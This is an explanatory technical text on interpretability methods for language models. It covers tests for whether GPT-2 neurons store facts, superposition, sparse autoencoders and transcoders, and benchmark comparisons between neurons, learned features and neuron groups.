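Suppose you suspect that four neurons in one layer of GPT-2 store the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

1. **Specific to the fact.** Zero the neurons on prompts about other capitals, and on other questions about Ireland. Include questions such as "James Joyce was born in", which have the same answer for a different reason. If the neurons matter there too, they may just promote "Dublin".
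2. **Stable under paraphrase.** Choose the neurons on some wordings and test them on others. GPT-2 needs the answer at the end, so use prompts such as "Ireland's capital city is" and "The Irish government sits in the capital,".
3. **Effective when removed.** Set the neurons to zero and, separately, to their average activations, and record the logit of "Dublin" as well as its probability. If little changes, look for other neurons or layers that could supply the same answer before ruling the neurons out.
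4. **Compared with random neurons of the same layer.** Draw 1,000 random sets of four neurons whose contributions on the prompt are about as long, and zero each set. If 30 of these sets lower the logit at least as much as yours does, you would see an effect that large by chance about 3% of the time. If you tried several layers or sets of neurons before settling on these four, repeat the test on new facts.

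A set of neurons can pass all four tests even if it only relays an answer that an earlier layer computed. One check is to project the residual stream onto the vocabulary just before the layer. If "Dublin" already ranks near the top, the neurons are probably amplifying the answer. If it doesn't, an earlier layer may still have supplied the answer in a form that the projection can't show. A second check is then to patch in the layer's input from a prompt about another country and see whether the neurons' activations change with it.

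## Choosing between neurons, groups of neurons and learned features

If a small set of neurons fails the tests for storing a fact, the layer may not hold the fact, or it may spread the fact over many more neurons than the analyst tested. The second explanation is plausible because many neurons respond to several patterns, and few of GPT-2's neurons recur from one training run to another. The main alternatives to studying single neurons are grouping neurons that fire together and training a second network to rewrite the activations in terms of new units.

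### More features than neurons

A model may represent more properties of the text, which researchers call features, than a layer has neurons. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, but each can still have its own direction in the hidden vector if the directions overlap. This is called superposition.

In the earlier example of a four-neuron layer that stored six facts, each fact (A to F) switches on a different pair of neurons, so A has the hidden vector (1, 1, 0, 0), B has (1, 0, 1, 0) and F has (0, 0, 1, 1).

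Two features that share a neuron have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Neuron 1 fires on features A, B and C, so it is polysemantic, even though each feature has one clear meaning. The neuron has no good label, so reading more of the examples that activate it most strongly won't produce one.

The features can still be recovered. Adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1, and replacing a negative result with zero gives 1 when A is present and 0 when any other single feature is. The same calculation works for the other five pairs, but it fails when features occur together. If A and F are both present, all four neurons are active and the calculation gives 1 for all six features. Superposition is therefore practical only if features rarely occur together. If each feature occurs on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, only about 5% of the tokens with A will also have another feature.

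### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders separate features

A sparse autoencoder learns recipes like these from recorded activations. For a recorded vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec

where f has one coordinate per feature. Training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of f at zero. In the example, W_enc would have six columns, each adding up one pair of neurons, every entry of b_enc would be −1, and each row of W_dec would write one pair back.

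The autoencoder must keep f sparse, because otherwise it could reproduce x by mixing many meaningless features. Some versions penalise the total activation. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU autoencoders set activations below a learned threshold to zero.

A transcoder uses the same two formulas, but x is the MLP layer's input and x̂ has to match the layer's output. Each feature has a key (a column of W_enc) and a value (a row of W_dec). A transcoder is a wider MLP layer trained to imitate the original with only a few units active at a time.

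Sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023, and Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders in 2024, including a set for GPT-2 Small. In early tests, learned features were easier to describe than neurons, and much of the field switched to them. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because few of the studies systematically compared the learned features with the original layer's hidden activations.

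### Neurons on the standard benchmark

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in five models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They treated each neuron as a feature, with its value as the feature's output vector, and scored it using *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures designed for sparse autoencoders. They also tried keeping only the ten strongest neurons at each token. The table covers the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and its last column comes from an untrained model with random weights.

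| Measure | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Neurons, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1 | 0.160 | 1 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

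Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's output that the units reproduce, so the full set of neurons scores 1 by definition. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, such as a word's first letter, is spread over features other than its main one. Sparse probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a property such as sentiment from a handful of units. In auto-interpretation, GPT-4o describes a unit based on texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The last measure tests whether ablating 20 units can separate two entangled concepts, such as gender and profession.

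Neurons score better on absorption, and learned features score better on auto-interpretation and on removing spurious correlations, though Ye and colleagues warn that the last score changes a lot with the number of units ablated. The pattern is the same in Llama. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons nearly closes the gap in auto-interpretation, but those ten reproduce just 16% of the variation in the layer's output.

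Similar scores for neurons and autoencoders may mean only that the benchmark is bad at telling them apart. Even the random model's neurons score 0.798 on sparse probing, close to the trained neurons' 0.827, and their absorption is better than the autoencoder's. The auto-interpretation scores are also hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues describe the test, two of every 14 texts activate the unit, so answering "inactive" every time would score 0.86, more than any method in the table.

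The paper reports GPT-2 Small's scores only in plots. The most similar model in its tables is Pythia 160M, which has the same number of layers and neurons and also has no gate in its MLP layers. Its neurons scored 0.826 on sparse probing and 0.734 on auto-interpretation, close to the scores for neurons in Gemma 2 2B. They were far worse than Gemma's at keeping facts separate. When the researchers edited one attribute of an entity, such as the capital of Japan, the other attributes stayed the same with probability 0.41, compared with 0.95 for Gemma's neurons.

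One of the researchers also looked at 50 units of each kind in Gemma 2 2B, reading the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, without knowing which kind of unit it was.

| Unit | Surface pattern, such as one word | Concept | No clear pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

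Transcoder features were the most readable, mainly because more of them responded to surface patterns. Many units had no clear pattern, which is a useful correction to the earlier finding that every key in the Wikipedia model had at least one. Geva and colleagues used a much looser standard, accepting any pattern that fitted three of 25 prefixes.

Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of neurons and transcoder features to test whether the two get similar scores because they are largely the same units. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a transcoder feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For 41% of the neurons and 66% of the transcoder features, the best match was below 0.3. The unmatched features might be finer pieces of what the neurons encode, or they might be artifacts of the transcoder.

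### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to find out how much of a transcoder comes from the original layer. It calls a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with cosine similarities above 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance can't explain such a match. The match is still fairly loose, because at 0.7 only about half of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction.

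Unlike GPT-2, all these models have gated MLPs. A strongly active gated neuron responds roughly to the sum of its two input weight vectors when its activation is positive, and to their difference when its activation is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. A GPT-2 neuron has only one key and its activation never goes far below zero, so it can be counted as one unit.

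The table gives the percentage of active features that are neuron features, averaged over each half of the model's layers, for six of the 13 transcoders.

| Model | Neuron features in the late-half dictionaries | Share of active features, early half | Share of active features, late half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
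| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Across all 13 transcoders, the share ranged from 10% to 46% in the early half and from 14% to 59% in the late half, where it was above 50% for seven of them. It rose with depth in 11 of the 13, but the early figures are too high to say that copies of neurons appear only late. Neuron features make up much more of the activity than of the dictionary because they fire more than ten times as often as other features.

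Two tests suggest that many of the other features carry little information about the original layer. In the first, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, and nearly half of those were neuron features. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neurons if each is counted twice. Making the dictionary 30 times larger therefore added only about 12,000 features that reappeared.

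The second test used the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If a transcoder computes its output the way the MLP layer does, their Jacobians should be similar. In the same layer, a public transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Its neuron features alone did as well as the whole transcoder, while the other features alone reached about 0.05. The test covers only small changes to the input, and 0.3 isn't high.

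The first result depends on the type of transcoder. About 67,000 of the 262,000 features in a JumpReLU transcoder reappeared in a second run, but the transcoder had only 13,000 neuron features. Most of its repeatable features therefore weren't copies of neurons, and nobody has yet explained them, so it would be wrong to dismiss every feature that doesn't match a neuron.

Even so, very different sets of features can evidently reconstruct the same layer almost equally well. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised a transcoder's input directions to those of the neurons, the share of features whose input direction had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. In a comparison of the two starting points, the unexplained variance rose only from 0.195 to 0.209.

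Neurons also did well as a replacement for the full layer. Keeping only the strongest ones and passing their output through a trained linear correction changed the model's predictions less than using a transcoder did, but reproduced the layer's output less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours neurons because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve the predictions. Without the correction, the strongest neurons did badly.

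The clearest causal example is addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier research had traced much of the computation to 28 neurons in layer 18, and zeroing them cut accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In one transcoder, removing 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream cut accuracy to 31%. Of these features, 63 closely matched the neurons' output directions, and removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

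### Strong activations, weak activations and word pairs

Reading only the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly can make the neuron look clearer than it is, so Shabalin and Piotrowski measured coherence both at the top of the activation range and across the whole range. They showed a language model ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which set a new excerpt belonged to. This task is easy if the excerpts for each unit have something in common.

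Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the excerpts that activated each unit most strongly, but scored worse when the excerpts came from ten bands across the range of activations. This fits superposition, where a neuron takes part in several features. One feature may dominate the neuron's strongest activations, but the others also contribute to its weaker ones.

Neurons do worst on very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and collected passages that contained either the whole pair or only one of its words. For each pair, they chose the unit from the first six layers that best distinguished the two kinds of passage, then checked whether the pair appeared in the passage of ordinary web text that activated the unit most strongly.

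| Model | Units | Pair appears in the strongest example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features, ordinary TopK training | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features, modified training | 21.7% |

Transcoders can find units for word pairs that no single neuron represents, but how often they do depends heavily on the model and the training method. One modified training method made the transcoder reconstruct the layer from subsets of its features as well as from the full set.

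The neurons still hold the information, though, and a few of them together can detect a pair that none of them detects alone. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a passage with the pair higher than one without it. In Gemma's first six layers, the best single neuron had an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, and eight neurons together averaged at least 0.98.

### Factoring activations into groups of neurons

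Neurons that respond to the word "red" show what a useful group might look like. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that fires on "red" alone. Its output direction has a similarity of 0.73 with that of the first neuron, and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons, including the colour neuron. An analyst can understand this feature by looking at the neurons that make it up.

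Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups directly, without a transcoder. They record the activations after the nonlinearity and arrange them in a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation then approximates it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group, listing how much each neuron belongs to it. Each column of Y lists how much of each group is present at one token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method can only add groups together. Suppose three neurons have these activations:

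| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Two groups of neurons, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), account for all the activations. Token 1 contains two units of the first group, token 2 three units of the second, and token 3 one of each. Neuron 1 belongs to both groups and fires on all three tokens, so its activation alone wouldn't show which group is present.

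The algorithm starts with random numbers and alternates between two steps. It finds the best Z by least squares while holding Y fixed, then holds Z fixed and multiplies each entry of Y by a nonnegative factor that improves the fit. It also keeps only the largest entries in each group and sets the others to zero. Shafran and colleagues kept 1% of the neurons in most models and 5% (about 154 neurons per group) in GPT-2 Small. Multiplying a group by the layer's output matrix gives the group's output vector, so vocabulary projection works on groups too.

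Finding these groups requires little data. The main experiments used 200 sentences about 20 concepts and looked for 100 to 400 groups. GPT-4o-mini described each group from the tokens where it was most active, then wrote new sentences with and without the described concept. More than three quarters of the groups matched the sentences with the concept better than those without it, and results in GPT-2 Small followed the same trend. On this test, groups did about as well as public sparse autoencoders.

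The steering experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers added a group's output vector while the model continued the words "I think that", using seven strengths in both the positive and negative directions. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2, and the researchers used the best combined score for each group. Groups scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested. They often matched or outscored difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it.

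The scores were low. In Llama, the groups averaged 0.10 out of a possible 2 in layer 0 and 0.45 in layer 23, the best layer. In later layers, all methods based their descriptions on the tokens each vector promotes, so the test partly checked whether pushing the model towards certain tokens makes it produce them. Groups are better than the alternatives here, but most still don't give reliable control over the text.

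For GPT-2, the best causal evidence comes from an experiment on neuron groups for the days of the week. Shafran and colleagues found groups for all seven days in GPT-2 Large and separated the neurons shared by all the groups from those specific to one day. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by between 0.5 and 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. The exceptions were adjacent days, with Thursday's neurons also raising "Wednesday" a little and Saturday's raising "Sunday".

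A neuron from the shared set would look like a general weekday neuron, and one from the Thursday set might look like a neuron that suppresses Monday. Both labels would be accurate, but neither would explain how the layer favours "Thursday", because that takes both sets. The experiment didn't include random groups of the same size, so some of the smaller changes may have nothing to do with weekdays.

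### Which unit to report

The right unit depends on the question, and the cheapest one that answers it is usually the best choice.

| Question | Unit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the answer depend on this layer, and what does the layer write overall? | Whole layer | One extra run per layer, with no account of what happens inside |
| What does this neuron respond to, and what changes without it? | Neuron | No training, but its weaker activations may stay unexplained |
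| How does the layer represent a concept that I can write sentences about? | Group of neurons | A few hundred sentences and one factorisation per layer; the groups depend on the sentences |
| What rare or specific patterns does the layer detect that I haven't thought of? | Learned feature | Training, reconstruction error and differences between training runs |

A neuron is worth reporting on its own if its label holds across its whole range of activations and ablating it has the effect that the label predicts. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large comes close to meeting both conditions. Anyone with the model's weights can check a claim about a neuron, whereas checking a claim about a learned feature also requires the dictionary it came from. Arora and colleagues found in Llama that a circuit made of neurons can be as small as one made of learned features.

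Groups make more sense when several neurons fire together and each has only part of the effect. A factorisation of 200 sentences can only find concepts that those sentences contain, so it's best to test the groups on other text. The number of groups is also a choice, and in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, asking for more groups made them worse at detecting their concepts. Groups need the same random-neuron control as any other set of neurons.

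Learned features take the most work. Training a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B takes about three hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU. GPT-2 Small is much smaller, and both autoencoders and transcoders for it are already public, so for this model more of the work is in checking the results. The autoencoder in the benchmark table left 30% of the variation in Gemma's layer unexplained, and that part could contain the effect an analyst is looking for. Any experiment that replaces the layer's output with a reconstruction should report how much the replacement alone changes the predictions.

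Before reporting a transcoder feature in GPT-2, you can compare its input direction with every key in the layer and its output direction with every value. This takes two matrix multiplications, provided that the keys and the transcoder treat LayerNorm's gain in the same way. If one neuron matches in both directions and fires on the same tokens, it's simpler to report the neuron. If none does, you can test the feature by looking for it in a second transcoder trained with a different seed, and by ablating it to see whether the model's output changes as you'd expect from its label.
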